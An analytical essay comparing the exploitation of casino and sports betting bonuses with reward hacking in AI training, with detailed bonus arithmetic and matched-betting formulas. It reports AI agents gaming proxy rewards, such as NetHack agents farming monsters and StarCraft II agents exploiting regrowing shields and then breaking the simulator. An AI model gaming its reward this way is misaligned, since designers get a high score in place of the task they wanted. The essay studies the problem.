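# What the exploitation of betting bonuses shows about designing rewards for AI

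## How a betting bonus resembles a reward given to an AI system

Gambling operators, the companies that run betting sites and online casinos, have offered bonuses since the late 1990s. A bonus is money or a bet that an operator gives a customer on stated conditions. Some customers have found ways to profit from the conditions, and operators have repeatedly rewritten them in response. People who train AI systems have a similar problem because, like operators, they reward something they can measure in the hope of getting something else. They score a system's behaviour with a number, the reward, and training sometimes produces behaviour that earns a high score without doing what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

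American sports betting in early 2022 is a clear example. After the US Supreme Court allowed states to legalise online sports betting in 2018, operators competed for new customers state by state. In January 2022, Anschell, who lived in Washington State, travelled to Colorado with two friends to collect the sign-up offers (Anschell, 2022). In five days the three placed 106 bets and made a little over $50,300. They were lucky, since by their own estimate the expected profit was about half that. The figures are self-reported, and people who lose money this way are less likely to write guides to it, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

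The operators expected to lose money on a new customer's first bet, with the bonus attached, and to earn it back from customers who kept betting. Anschell wrote in a later comment that bettors like the Colorado group take the offers and "then never bet another dime". Jason Robins, chief executive of the operator DraftKings, had told investors in November 2021 that "people who are doing this for profit are not the players we want", and put bonus hunters at under a tenth of the audience, according to Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings CEO*. Robins later walked back the remark about profit, according to Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings CEO Jason Robins Renews Talk Of Higher Hold, Fewer Sharps*, but the commercial reasoning is hard to dispute.

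### The arithmetic of a bonus

A bookmaker makes money from the house edge, the share of each stake that it keeps on average. Suppose the two sides in a match are equally likely to win, and a successful $100 bet wins $90. Someone who makes that bet many times wins $90 about half the time and loses $100 the other half, so they lose an average of $5 per bet, which is a house edge of 5%.

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bonus can make it positive. Anschell works through the case of a free bet, which the operator funds. A customer who wins normally gets the winnings but not the stake. A $100 free bet at odds of 4-1, on an outcome with a one-in-five chance, has an expected value of 0.2 × $400 = $80. On an even-money outcome, the same free bet is worth only 0.5 × $100 = $50. So a customer who cares only about the bonus backs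 long shots, whatever the operator intended.

Operators protect themselves with a wagering requirement: the total a customer must stake before withdrawing bonus money, usually a multiple of the bonus. Take a $100 bonus with a ten-times requirement, on bets with a 5% edge. The customer has to stake $1,000, loses $50 on average in doing so, and keeps the equivalent of the other $50. More generally, a bonus of B dollars with a requirement of w times the bonus, on bets with house edge h, is worth

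B × (1 − w × h)

to a customer with enough money to see the requirement through. (Someone who runs out of money halfway stops losing at that point, so the formula is too gloomy at high multiples.)

At a 5% house edge, a bonus is worth nothing if the customer must stake twenty times its amount. Anschell found that requirement at DraftKings and theScore, and dismissed the offers as 5% cash back. In *How I made $3,000 gambling from home*, the journalist Max Read describes a Caesars offer in New York that same month with a much lower requirement. A customer who deposited $3,000 got $3,300 in bonus money, on condition of staking $3,300 once. At a 5% edge, that condition costs the customer about $165. After three or four days of mostly small bets with Caesars and three other operators, Read was $3,322.74 ahead.

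Some requirements have been far higher than either. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, reports multiples of up to 60 in its *Bingo and casino technical requirements*. It also accepts that operators sometimes need a low requirement to stop people from simply taking the "free" money.

### How a reward trains an AI system

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, the AI system in training, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated workshop, and a program gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then makes small changes to the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, so that behaviour followed by high reward becomes more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward and the design of the environment.

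*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The owner wants everything back where it belongs, but the reward measures visible clutter, so the robot scores just as well by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. Visible clutter is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the designer bases the reward on instead of what they want.

Designers use proxies partly because the real goal can be useless as a training signal. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return it to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent with no other reward has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning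 towards a distant goal is called reward shaping. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as performing well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one. Theorists also have a more precise definition, based on whether the two rewards rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, but the simpler one is enough for a comparison with betting bonuses.

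### Matching the parts

| Betting | AI training |
| --- | --- |
| The operator, who wants customers that stay and lose | The designer, who wants a task done |
| The bonus terms | The proxy reward |
| A method: which bets to place, and in what order | A policy |
| Bettors, who try methods and copy the ones that pay | The training process, which adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well |
| Revised terms | A patch: a change to rules or rewards meant to stop a known exploit |

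The operator rewards a stand-in for much the same reason as the NetHack researchers do, which is that the result it wants comes too late. An operator cares about lifetime value, its total profit from a customer. According to Legal Sports Report, Robins told the same investors that states other than New Jersey would take two or three years to become profitable. An operator can't wait that long to decide who should get a welcome bonus, so it pays for what it can see in the first week, deposits and stakes, and hopes that the customers who make them will keep betting and losing for a long time. If Robins had the share of bonus hunters about right, that hope is reasonable for most customers.

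Bonus terms can be as intricate as a reward function. Operators often count stakes on different games at different rates, a practice known as game weighting. In an example relayed by the Gambling Commission, a £100 bonus must be wagered ten times, and roulette counts at 30%. Each £1 bet on roulette adds 30p towards the £1,000 target, so a customer who plays only roulette must bet about £3,333. A designer who lowers the points for gold in NetHack makes the same sort of adjustment.

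Bettors resemble a training process only as a group. One person tries a few offers and stops, but Anschell ranked the offers by expected dollars per hour and published the method, and soon an acquaintance was coaching five people through it in Virginia. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar growth in AI training as amplification, in which a scoring error that hardly matters at first becomes common because optimisation favours it. One limit of the comparison is that bettors know what the operator hoped for, whereas the NetHack agents were unaware that anyone objected.

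Operators can then change the terms of a bonus that customers have exploited. Eight days after the guide appeared, Anschell listed Colorado offers that operators had already withdrawn or cut. MaximBet had raised the wagering requirement on a $2,000 deposit match (a bonus equal to the customer's deposit) from one times to three times. PlayUp had reduced a $750 match to $200. WynnBet had replaced insurance on a first bet of up to $1,000 with $200 of credit for a $10 bet. Anschell expected more cuts as people took the bonuses and left. Exploitation is a plausible but unproven explanation for these changes, because operators seldom give their reasons and may cut a launch offer simply because the launch is over.

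Researchers built a test for teams of AI agents in the computer game StarCraft II and rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies regrow their shields. The agents stopped killing these units and instead let the shields recover and shot them down again, which earned more reward than a kill. Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers patched this, the agents managed to break the simulator itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses the term co-adaptation for sequences in which a policy exploits the evaluator, someone repairs the evaluator, and further optimisation responds to the repair.

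Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, which the designer fixes by changing what earns reward, from an environment with a bug or a missing constraint, which the designer fixes by changing the environment. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Both faults occur in betting. A large bonus with a one-times wagering requirement is a generous reward, and an operator can make it less generous by raising the requirement. But according to Read, Caesars customers could also, for a while, cancel a bet and withdraw the cash as though the bet had settled. This was a flaw in the system around the bonus, so raising the requirement would not have fixed it. Caesars seems to have fixed the flaw directly.

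### Three meanings of "bonus abuse"

Operators call almost any way of profiting from a bonus against its purpose "bonus abuse". The term covers different kinds of conduct that any comparison with AI has to distinguish.

Much of the exploitation of betting bonuses is lawful play within the terms. Anschell told readers to give their real address and read every offer's conditions. The guide also recommends removing the risk by betting on both sides of a game, each with a different operator. It describes this as always acceptable because neither operator sees the customer's bets with the other. Operators may still want to get rid of such customers. Anschell warned that a winning bettor could expect a limit of about $5 a bet within a couple of months. Such a limit restricts the account without any finding that the customer broke a rule.

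Other bettors do break the rules, but under their own names. Caesars did not count bets at odds shorter than −300, where a customer stakes $300 to win $100, and it voided bets on opposite sides of the same line. Customers can read and obey those rules, but vaguer ones are harder to follow. Lusty (2017), in *Online gambling*, a speech for Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, objected to terms against "low risk betting strategies" that let the operator decide afterwards what they covered. CMS's *Gambling Commission agrees voluntary settlement with TGP Europe and Fesuge* (2017) describes a 2016 case in which operators suspended more than 5,000 accounts under a clause that did not define abuse.

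Fraud is a different case. In February 2026 a US grand jury indicted two Connecticut men over a scheme to collect new-customer bonuses from FanDuel and other operators. The IRS's *Glastonbury men charged with using thousands of stolen identities to defraud FanDuel* (2026) describes allegations that the men used accounts in the names of about 3,000 identity-theft victims and had made about $3 million in profit since 2021. An indictment does not establish that the allegations are true.

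Bonus play is a pure case of optimising a specified reward only when the bettor follows the law and the bonus terms. The bettor then does what the operator offered to pay for, so an operator that dislikes the result should examine its terms. When a bettor uses a stolen identity, the operator offers money for a new customer and does not get one. Better identity checks might prevent this, but better terms would not help much. When a bettor breaks a clear rule, the operator has already specified what it will not pay for and only has to detect the breach.

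Real cases are not always so easy to classify. Lusty asked operators to separate restrictions on play from terms against fraud, collusion and the use of multiple accounts, but grouped "exploitation of loopholes" with fraud. A loophole may just be a term that the operator wishes it had written differently.

### Questions for the betting record

It would be useful to know whether bettors found other ways to profit after an operator raised a wagering requirement or excluded a game, and whether rules against one particular trick lasted as long as changes to what the operator paid for. Many operators also began restricting individual bettors, and a reward designer might ask what that achieved that rewriting the offer had not.

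Repairs also have drawbacks, because terms aimed at skilled bettors bind everyone who takes the bonus, including people who never meant to exploit it. In February 2022, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned in the New York State Senate's *Consumer Alert* about welcome offers that sound like free money but often have conditions customers do not know about. How much did ordinary customers lose to conditions meant for a few? When regulators removed some of those conditions, what did operators replace them with?

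Researchers can investigate versions of most of these questions directly in AI systems by changing one part of a reward and training again. The betting record is less controlled, consisting of a long series of offers and revisions by companies with money at stake. The two kinds of evidence might support different conclusions, because a crowd of bettors differs substantially from a training algorithm.

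## Online casino bonuses from 1996 to the late 2000s: paying customers to stake money

InterCasino, a company based in Antigua, took the first bet over the internet in January 1996, according to *Edging your bets* (Banks, 2013). By January 2001, casinos were advertising bonuses by mass email. That month, an advertisement from Oldies Online Casino (2001) reached a mailing list for programmers working on the Linux operating system. It offered new and existing members a 25% holiday bonus and mentioned no conditions, though the casino's website may have listed some.

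Operators published very little about what such offers cost them. Most of the surviving evidence is players' guides, a newspaper column and reviews on websites that promoted casinos. It can show that a particular bonus term existed by a particular date, but not which casino thought of it first or how much money bettors took from the industry as a whole.

### The value of a bonus that customers could withdraw

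A typical sign-up offer matched the customer's deposit and set a wagering requirement, as a multiple either of the bonus or of the deposit and bonus together. The formula given earlier for the value of a bonus assumed that the customer finishes the requirement. A more general one is

value = B − h × (expected total staked)

where B is again the bonus and h the house edge. The average losses on separate bets add up, so the cost depends only on the total staked, however the customer varies the size of the bets. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (2026) contains a proof for blackjack dealt from an endless supply of cards, where the size of a bet can't affect the next hand. The same argument covers a customer who runs out of money, because that customer's later bets are simply zero.

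Take a $100 bonus with a 20-times requirement, so that the customer has to stake $2,000. Blackjack has a house edge of about 0.5% for someone who follows basic strategy, a published table of the best move for every hand. The requirement then costs $10 on average and leaves $90. On slot machines with a 4% edge it costs $80 and leaves $20. (Slot machines vary a lot, and casinos rarely stated the edge on a particular one, so 4% is only an assumption here and below.)

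Real offers in the mid-2000s were close to the blackjack case. *Recommended Minimum Bet Size for Casino Bonuses*, a player's guide from December 2004, describes a casino called StarLuck that added $100 to a $100 deposit and required $1,600 in bets. The guide gives an expected profit of about $90. *Jeff Haney on a dying scheme to hustle online casinos*, a Las Vegas Sun column from August 2006, describes a typical offer from the recent past as a $100 bonus on a $200 deposit, with $3,000 to bet at blackjack. The customer could expect to lose $15 on those bets and finish $85 ahead.

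This work was slow but fairly safe. According to *Recommended Minimum Bet Size for Casino Bonuses*, a beginner betting $1 a hand needed five to eight hours to finish the StarLuck requirement, earned $11 to $18 an hour, and had less than a 0.01% chance of losing everything first. At $5 a hand, the requirement took little more than an hour, but the chance of losing everything rose to about 4%. The guide advised beginners to bet the minimum, partly because it held that someone betting $5 was as likely to lose money as to make it. That is mistaken, since the guide's own figures, an average profit of $90 and a standard deviation of about $96, imply a loss roughly one time in six.

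The customers who did this called themselves advantage players, and casinos and others called them bonus hustlers. Haney describes them working from step-by-step guidebooks and trading lists of casinos that paid and casinos that didn't. They did not all understand the mathematics. In an undated post on a British forum for computer hobbyists, *Cobras casino bonus bagging thread*, the author says that a player wins about 49% of the time, so a £100 bonus should end up as £98. But a 49% chance of doubling a bet means an average loss of 2% on every bet, and someone who stakes the £100 ten times over would lose £20 on average. (The true cost at blackjack is nearer £5.) The author also believed that a good streak always follows a bad one. These mistakes mattered little, because the author told readers to track their stakes, keep their bets level and follow the strategy chart, and had copied those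 instructions from a website that got them right. Bettors could spread a profitable method without knowing why it worked, much as a training process reinforces rewarded behaviour without any understanding of why it is rewarded.

### Higher requirements and fewer games

An operator's simplest repair is to raise the requirement, but no single requirement works for all customers, because they lose at different rates. A 25-times requirement makes the $100 bonus worthless to a slots player facing a 4% house edge. Making it worthless to a blackjack player takes a 200-times requirement, which would cost a slots player who managed to finish it $800.

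*WebCam.com*, a review in an archive copy from October 2006, describes a casino that filmed live dealers in Costa Rica and matched deposits of up to $150. Customers had to stake the deposit and bonus 30 times, or 40 times if they lived in Israel, as the reviewer did. For a $50 deposit and a $50 bonus, the reviewer would have had to stake $4,000, and he or she thought this ridiculous and refused the bonus. Yet the terms, as the review describes them, did not exclude blackjack. If blackjack counted in full and had the usual 0.5% edge, meeting the requirement would cost $20 on average, leaving $30 of the bonus. At roulette, with an edge of 2.7% on a wheel with one zero, it would cost $108. The higher multiple put off the reviewer, but a patient blackjack player could still have made a profit.

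Game weighting is a more precise fix. With blackjack weighted at 10%, the 20-times requirement on a $100 bonus becomes $20,000 of blackjack, which costs $100 and uses up the whole bonus. The operator assumes that its weights reflect how much each game earns. A bettor looks for the game with the lowest ratio of house edge to weight. With blackjack at 10%, that game is slots, and the bonus is worth $20. If the operator had weighted blackjack at 40%, the bettor would have stayed with it, at a cost of $25.

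Casinos were weighting stakes by game by 2005 at the latest, at least in their loyalty schemes. *Roxy Palace* (2005), a review from the same site, describes a players' club that awarded a point for every $10 staked on slots or keno (a lottery game), but only one for every $25 on video poker and most table games. Weighting is a heavy burden on a player who likes blackjack and has no interest in beating the casino. Staking $20,000 at $5 a hand takes 4,000 hands, or 13 to 20 hours at the beginner's pace in the 2004 guide.

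An excluded game has a weighting of zero. Roxy Palace excluded blackjack, baccarat, craps, roulette, sic bo (a dice game) and all video poker from its sign-up bonus, leaving slots and keno. The wagering requirement was otherwise modest, at nine times the combined deposit and bonus, or $1,800 on the largest offer of $100 for a $100 deposit. Staking that amount would have cost $9 at blackjack but cost $72 on slots with a 4% edge, so excluding blackjack reduced the bonus's value from $91 to $28.

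The reviewer, who liked Roxy Palace's slots, tried to complete the requirement on a $50 deposit. The casino had added a second bonus of $7.50 for using a particular payment method, which raised the total to be staked from $900 to $1,187.50. The reviewer phoned and had the $7.50 removed. This was sensible because staking the extra $287.50 on slots with a 4% edge would cost $11.50 on average, more than the bonus was worth. After a few hours the remaining balance looked hopeless, so the reviewer raised the bets and ran out of money in about ten minutes, having staked $356.64 in all. The true edge can't be inferred from one unlucky session. But slots pay out in rarer and larger amounts than blackjack, so customers restricted to slots are more likely to lose everything before they meet the requirement.

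Haney reported that by August 2006 most casinos prohibited blackjack with any sort of bonus. This claim may be too broad. The year before, Roxy Palace's payment-method bonus had excluded only roulette and craps. A customer who deposited $100 to get the $15 bonus could have staked the required $575 at blackjack with an expected loss of less than $3.

Other exclusions applied to how customers played. WebCam.com did not count "risk free" bets, meaning bets on opposite outcomes, such as red and black at roulette or the player and the banker at baccarat. Someone who bets $10 on each colour breaks even unless the ball lands on zero, which happens one time in 37 and loses the full $20. The average loss is still 2.7% of the money staked, so opposite bets remove nearly all the risk of meeting a requirement but don't reduce its average cost.

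The rule therefore worked only against customers who wanted a nearly certain profit. A bettor willing to accept some luck could bet on one side at a time, or play blackjack, without giving up any expected profit. At baccarat, where backing both sides costs about 1.2% of the total staked, meeting the 30-times requirement on a $50 bonus would have cost about $35 and left a nearly certain $15. The rule stopped that, and it barely affected ordinary customers, since hardly anyone bets on red and black together for fun.

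Some operators set different wagering requirements for customers from different countries. Roxy Palace offered returning customers a matching bonus that required them to wager ten times the deposit and bonus, or 20 times if they were from Israel or Denmark. The reviewer took this as a measure against bonus hustlers and wondered why the casino didn't just leave them out, since the offer was by invitation. If the reviewer was right, the casino was treating residence as evidence of intent. Danish customers who simply liked slots also faced the doubled requirement.

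### Why going bust can pay

All these calculations are for a customer who makes small bets and meets the requirement. When meeting it is expensive, a customer may do better with a betting strategy that usually ends before the requirement is met.

Bettors knew this by August 2006. A blog post from that month, *Example of increasing your EV by betting appropriately* (2006), works through an offer of a $100 bonus on a $100 deposit, with $2,500 to stake at a 0.5% house edge. With tiny bets, the customer finishes with an average of $187.50. The post then suggests starting with a bet of the whole $200, a slight improvement that carries "a ton of risk". About half the time, the customer loses it at once and never has to stake the other $2,300. By the formula, this saves about $6 on average, which most people would think too little for the risk.

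The saving is larger when the wagering requirement costs more to complete. Suppose the requirement is 40 times a $100 bonus, the deposit is also $100, and the customer can play only games with a 4% house edge. Staking the required $4,000 costs $160 on average. A customer who makes very small bets therefore ends with about $40 of the original $200, which is $60 less than they deposited.

Now suppose that the customer stakes all $200 at once on a 10% chance that returns 9.6 times the stake. This bet also has a 4% edge. Nine times in ten the customer loses the $100 deposit and stops. One time in ten the balance becomes $1,920, and the customer goes on to stake the remaining $3,800 in small bets, at an average cost of $152, and withdraws about $1,768. The average result is

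0.1 × $1,768 − $100 = $76.80

The formula gives the same answer. The customer always stakes the first $200 but stakes the other $3,800 only one time in ten, so the expected total staked is $580. The expected loss on that is $23.20, so the bonus is worth $100 − $23.20 = $76.80.

The wagering requirement was supposed to collect $160 from every customer. It collects most of that only from customers who still have money, and nine in ten long-shot bettors have none left. Doubling the requirement to 80 times the bonus does far more damage to ordinary customers than to the bettors it was meant to stop. The cautious customer loses the whole $200 before meeting the requirement and is out $100 instead of $60. The long-shot bettor's average profit falls only from about $77 to $61, and it would fall by less with a bet at even longer odds.

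The size of the wagering requirement also changes which betting method is most profitable. When the requirement is low, customers who make small bets give up almost no profit, and the casino gets hours of play from people who might come to like it. When the requirement is high, the best plan is to gamble everything in the first minute. A penalty that applies only to attempts that last long enough to incur it could similarly surprise someone designing a reward for an AI system.

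The extreme case is the no-deposit bonus, which a customer gets for registering. The customer risks none of their own money, so the bonus's expected cash value can't fall below zero, however large the wagering requirement. According to the review *Piggs Peak*, archived in October 2006, the casino of that name set a higher requirement on its $15 no-deposit bonus than on its deposit bonus. A higher requirement reduces how often customers cash out, but they can lose only time.

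### Limits on bets and on winnings

Casinos can block the single large bet directly with a maximum-bet rule, which bars customers who accept a bonus from staking more than, say, $5 at a time until they have met the wagering requirement. It is unclear when casinos adopted such rules. Lusty described them as one of the restrictions the Competition and Markets Authority had found by 2017, but they may be much older.

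The size of the swings from small bets depends on the game, though the operator assumes they are small. The figures below use the same offer as before, with a $100 deposit, a $100 bonus, $4,000 to stake and a 4% edge. The customer plays until the requirement is complete or the money runs out. The last two rows replace the bet limit with a rule that nobody may withdraw more than $500.

| Rule | Method | Average result for the customer |
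| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | Very small bets | −$60 |
| No limit | All $200 on a 10% chance returning 9.6 times the stake | +$77 |
| $5 a bet | $5 bets at nearly even money | roughly −$27 |
| $5 a bet | $5 bets on a 1% chance returning 96 times the stake | about +$66 |
| $500 withdrawal limit | All $200 on a 10% chance, then small bets | −$50 |
| $500 withdrawal limit | All $200 on a 29% chance returning 3.26 times the stake, then small bets | about +$47 |

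The $5 bet limit works in a game that pays nearly even money, because customers usually stake most of the $4,000 before going bust. It has little effect in a game that pays rare, large prizes. Two-thirds of customers who play the 1% game lose 40 bets in a row and go bust after staking $200. The rest win at least $480, and some of them complete the requirement with a large balance. A customer facing a bet limit therefore does best on the slot machine with the rarest big prizes, and an operator that wants to prevent this has to exclude those machines too.

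Ordinary customers could break a maximum-bet rule without meaning to. Lusty objected that nothing stopped a customer from placing too large a bet, and that the operator could then take the winnings and even the unspent deposit. A casino's software could refuse the bet instead, so that a customer who tried to place a prohibited $6 bet would lose nothing, rather than later forfeiting a $600 balance.

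A limit on winnings caps the large prize instead. The operator assumes that the bettor needs a jackpot to make the plan worthwhile. As the last rows of the table show, the limit makes a very long shot pointless, because the customer bears all the risk and the casino keeps most of the prize. The bettor can respond by aiming for exactly the limit. In the example, this requires a balance of $652 after the first bet, because finishing the requirement will cost another $152. The limit reduces the value of the bonus to this bettor from $77 to $47, while its value to the cautious customer is still −$60.

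*Cobras casino bonus bagging thread*, a forum thread, describes a promotion at Blackjack Ballroom that lent new customers £500 for an hour and let them keep up to £200 of their winnings. It advises betting heavily and stopping at £700. In a fair game, the chance of getting from £500 to £700 before losing everything is 500/700, or 71%, so this strategy would win an average of about £143 in bonus money. The casino then required a £20 deposit and £6,000 of stakes, 30 times the £200 bonus, which would cost about £30 at blackjack.

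A customer who didn't know about the limit on winnings might run the £500 up to £900, be credited with only £200 of the £400 won, and feel cheated. Or they might keep playing at £700, when they could gain nothing more and could still lose it all. People who never work out the best way to play under such a limit are the most likely to lose money because of it.

### Bonuses that casinos deducted at withdrawal

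Casinos also offered non-withdrawable bonuses, which players called "sticky". Customers could bet with the bonus, but the casino deducted it when they cashed out. Someone who deposited $100, got a $100 bonus and finished with $200 could withdraw only $100. Operators assumed that a bonus nobody could withdraw was worth nothing to customers who played only for profit.

In a fair game, one with no house edge, the value of such a bonus is easy to work out. Let D be the deposit and B the bonus, and suppose that the customer plays until the balance either reaches a target T or falls to zero. Because the game is fair, the average final balance equals the starting balance. The chance of reaching the target must therefore be (D + B)/T. A customer who gets there withdraws T − B, and one who doesn't gets nothing. After subtracting the deposit, the average result is

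(D + B)/T × (T − B) − D = B × (1 − (D + B)/T)

A customer who deposits $100, receives a $100 bonus and plays until they either reach $1,000 or lose everything has an expected profit of $80. They reach the target one time in five and withdraw $900, because the casino keeps the $100 bonus. Lower targets give a smaller expected profit.

| Target balance | Chance of reaching it | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
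| $250 | 80% | $20 |
| $400 | 50% | $50 |
| $1,000 | 20% | $80 |
| $10,000 | 2% | $98 |

Careful play has become useless, but reckless play is worth nearly as much as it would be with an ordinary bonus, because the casino gets its $100 back only from customers who finish with money in the account. Reckless players usually lose everything, including their deposits, so they rarely repay the bonus. A house edge reduces the profit but does not change this pattern. With a 4% edge, a single bet of $200 aiming for $1,000 is worth about $73.

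Ordinary customers do much worse from the same change. Someone who deposits $100, gets a $100 bonus and stakes $2,000 on slots with a 4% edge, in small bets, ends with $120 on average. If the bonus is withdrawable, they take home all $120 and are $20 ahead, but if it isn't, they take home $20 and have lost $80 of their deposit. Many may not have known which kind they had. Under the WebCam.com terms, the casino put bonus money in a separate account, took stakes from there first and paid winnings into the customer's cash account. *WebCam.com* was written by someone who reviewed casinos' terms for a website and couldn't tell from these whether the bonus could be withdrawn. Years later, British officials had similar trouble with other operators. Lusty reported that some matters were still unclear to the authority's staff after operators had demonstrated their games.

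A requirement could also go wrong in simpler ways. A reader who commented on the 2004 guide pointed out that StarLuck took a day to update its display of how much a customer had staked. The reader hadn't known this, and had staked about $5,000 more than required and lost everything.

### Better terms for customers who came back

Roxy Palace restricted its sign-up bonus to slots and keno, but *Roxy Palace*, a review of the casino, says that other games counted towards the requirements on bonuses for regular customers. The reviewer approved, reasoning that easier terms later would weed out hustlers without punishing regular players. This shifted some of the reward from making a first deposit to coming back, which is closer to what a casino wants to pay for. A patient hustler could come back too, and there are no figures on how many did, but the casino could at least look at a customer's earlier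 play before offering another bonus.

Haney declared in 2006 that the golden age of bonus hustling was over. This was probably about right for the safe $85 at blackjack. Judging by the arithmetic above, bettors who could tolerate losing nine times out of ten still had profitable offers, but pursuing them was very different from earning $15 an hour a dollar at a time. One bettor in Banks's study, who had started with casino bonuses before the casinos "got wise", found the later requirements not worth the trouble and had moved mainly to bookmakers' sports bonuses.

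## Free bets and matched betting since 2000: profits made across several firms

Sports bonuses, which drew bettors away from casinos in the 2000s, suited people who disliked risk. A football match has the same result at every bookmaker, so a customer can use one firm's promotion to bet on one side and cover the other side with a different firm. Bettors call this matched betting. A roulette spin settles bets only at the casino where it takes place, so a customer who wanted to cover both red and black had to do it there, and the casino could forbid it.

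Matched betting can be done with two bookmakers, but in football the method is clumsy. The match may be a draw, so someone who has backed the home team needs two more bets, on the draw and on the away team. Betting exchanges made this much easier. Betfair launched in Britain in 2000 and let people bet directly against each other, which Laffey (2005), in *Against the Odds?*, calls its radical innovation. One customer backs an outcome and another lays it, meaning they bet against it. Like a bookmaker, the layer keeps the backer's stake if the outcome fails and pays the winnings if it happens. The exchange takes a small commission. A single lay bet against the home team replaces the two extra bets, because it wins whether that team draws or loses.

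Suppose a bookmaker gives a customer a £50 free bet that pays winnings only, and the customer uses it on a team at decimal odds of 5.0. (Decimal odds are the total that a winning bet returns for each £1 staked, including the stake.) The exchange offers odds of 5.2 on the same team and charges 5% commission on winnings. The customer lays the team for £38.83. If the team wins, the free bet pays £200 and the lay bet loses £163.09. If it doesn't, the free bet pays nothing and the lay bet makes £36.89 after commission. The customer gains about £36.90 either way, but needs about £163 in the exchange account to place the lay bet.

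Customers of an exchange can either accept an existing offer or post their own and wait. Whelan reports in *Agreeing to Disagree* that people who post offers get better odds on average, but their offers may not be accepted. A matched bettor who waits for a better price could reach kick-off with only one of the two bets placed, so it is usually worth accepting slightly worse odds.

The method spread through forums, newspapers and paid services. A 2010 article about free World Cup bets in the Guardian's money pages introduced it to Banks, who then spent 18 months on a forum with over 2,000 members. Most members seemed to set aside between £1,000 and £50,000 for matched betting. They tried not to publicise it, partly because they thought promotions stayed simpler and more generous when few people exploited them. Save the Student's *Make money from Matched Betting (full guide)*, however, promises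 readers a first matched bet and up to £20 of profit for half an hour's work, and mentions websites that charge "handsomely" for the same information.

### Paying the winnings without the stake

A free bet is most valuable when the bookmaker returns the stake with the winnings, as with an ordinary bet. On those terms, a $100 free bet at odds of 1.061 on a favourite with a 90% chance of winning pays $106.11 nine times in ten, or $95.50 on average. That is almost as good as $100 in cash, and a small bet against the favourite would remove most of the remaining risk.

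Varsity's *Worth A Punt*, an undated article in a Cambridge student newspaper, describes roughly this. The writer uses a £50 free bet at a bookmaker, bets £50 against the same outcome on an exchange, and expects to finish with about £97 whatever happens, a profit of £47. At evens, the sum only works if the bookmaker returns the free stake. Otherwise a win at the bookmaker would merely cancel the loss at the exchange. (The writer then admits to having bet on the wrong thing.)

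Bookmakers' main fix was to pay the winnings on a free bet but keep the stake. The same free bet on the 90% favourite then pays $6.11 if it wins, or $5.50 on average. Whelan (2026), in *The Economics of Free Bets*, says bookmakers almost always offer free bets in this form because customers could otherwise make nearly risk-free money by using them on strong favourites. This is an economist's explanation, and operators may simply have liked being able to advertise $100 and pay out less. It is also unclear when most of them adopted the rule.

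The word "free" could also mislead customers. One television advertisement offered a "free bet" to anyone who backed a winner at 4/1 or longer in a televised race. The terms stated that winnings excluded the stake. The ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, found that customers had to put up their own money for the second bet and upheld a complaint about the advertisement.

### How much of a free bet a customer can guarantee

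The patch made favourites a poor use of a free bet, so matched bettors had to choose a different outcome. Whelan, an economist at University College Dublin, worked out which outcome is best for someone who hedges with a second bookmaker.

Consider a match between two players, A and B. Let p be the chance that A wins, and let m be the bookmakers' margin, which is another name for the house edge. Whelan assumes that they take the same margin on both players, so that the decimal odds are

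D_A = (1 − m)/p and D_B = (1 − m)/(1 − p)

With a margin of 4.5% and evenly matched players, both are 1.91, and a winning $100 bet makes $91.

A $1 free bet on A pays D_A − 1 if A wins and nothing otherwise. Its average value is

p × (D_A − 1) = 1 − m − p

This grows as p shrinks, which is why the free bet in Anschell's example was worth more at 4-1 than at even money. A customer who wants a certain profit also bets h dollars of their own money on B at another firm. They end up with (D_A − 1) − h if A wins, and with h × (D_B − 1) if B wins. The two are equal when

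h = (D_A − 1)/D_B

Putting this hedge stake back into either expression, and then replacing the odds with the formulas above, gives the guaranteed profit:

(1 − p)/(1 − m) − m/p

The hedge is an ordinary bet, so the customer loses a fraction m of its stake, h, on average. The guaranteed profit is therefore the average value of the free bet minus m × h. As A's chances fall, the free bet becomes more valuable but also needs a larger hedge. At a 5% chance and a 4.5% margin, each dollar of free bet is worth about 90 cents on average, but the customer must hedge it with $18 of their own money and loses an average of 81 cents on that hedge, which leaves a guaranteed profit of less than 10 cents. When p, A's chance of winning, is below m, the hedge costs more than the free bet is worth.

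The best choice is where these two effects balance. The slope of the guaranteed profit as p changes is −1/(1 − m) + m/p², and it is zero when

p = √(m(1 − m))

At a margin of 4.5%, that probability is 0.207, or about one in five, which corresponds to odds of about 4.6. The customer is then guaranteed about 61 cents per dollar of free bets.

When the bookmaker returns the stake, the same method gives 1 − m/p for each free dollar. Applying both formulas to a $100 free bet shows the patch's effect.

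| Chance that the free bet wins | Guaranteed profit, stake returned | Guaranteed profit, winnings only | Average profit without a hedge, winnings only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $95.00 | $5.47 | $5.50 |
| 50% | $91.00 | $43.36 | $45.50 |
| 20.7% | $78.26 | $61.30 | $74.80 |
| 10% | $55.00 | $49.24 | $85.50 |
| 5% | $10.00 | $9.48 | $90.50 |

The rule cut a matched bettor's guaranteed profit by about a third, from about $95 to about $61. It also changed the best bet to exploit from the strongest favourite on the list to a moderate underdog.

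A customer who liked to back favourites and knew nothing about hedging lost much more. The average value of a $100 free bet on a player with a 70% chance of winning fell from $95.50 to $25.50. Bookmakers may not regret that. Whelan (2026) suggests in *Specials and Free Bets*, a set of lecture slides from the same spring, that they hope customers will develop a taste for long shots and keep backing them with their own money, at worse average returns.

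### Testing the formula on tennis odds

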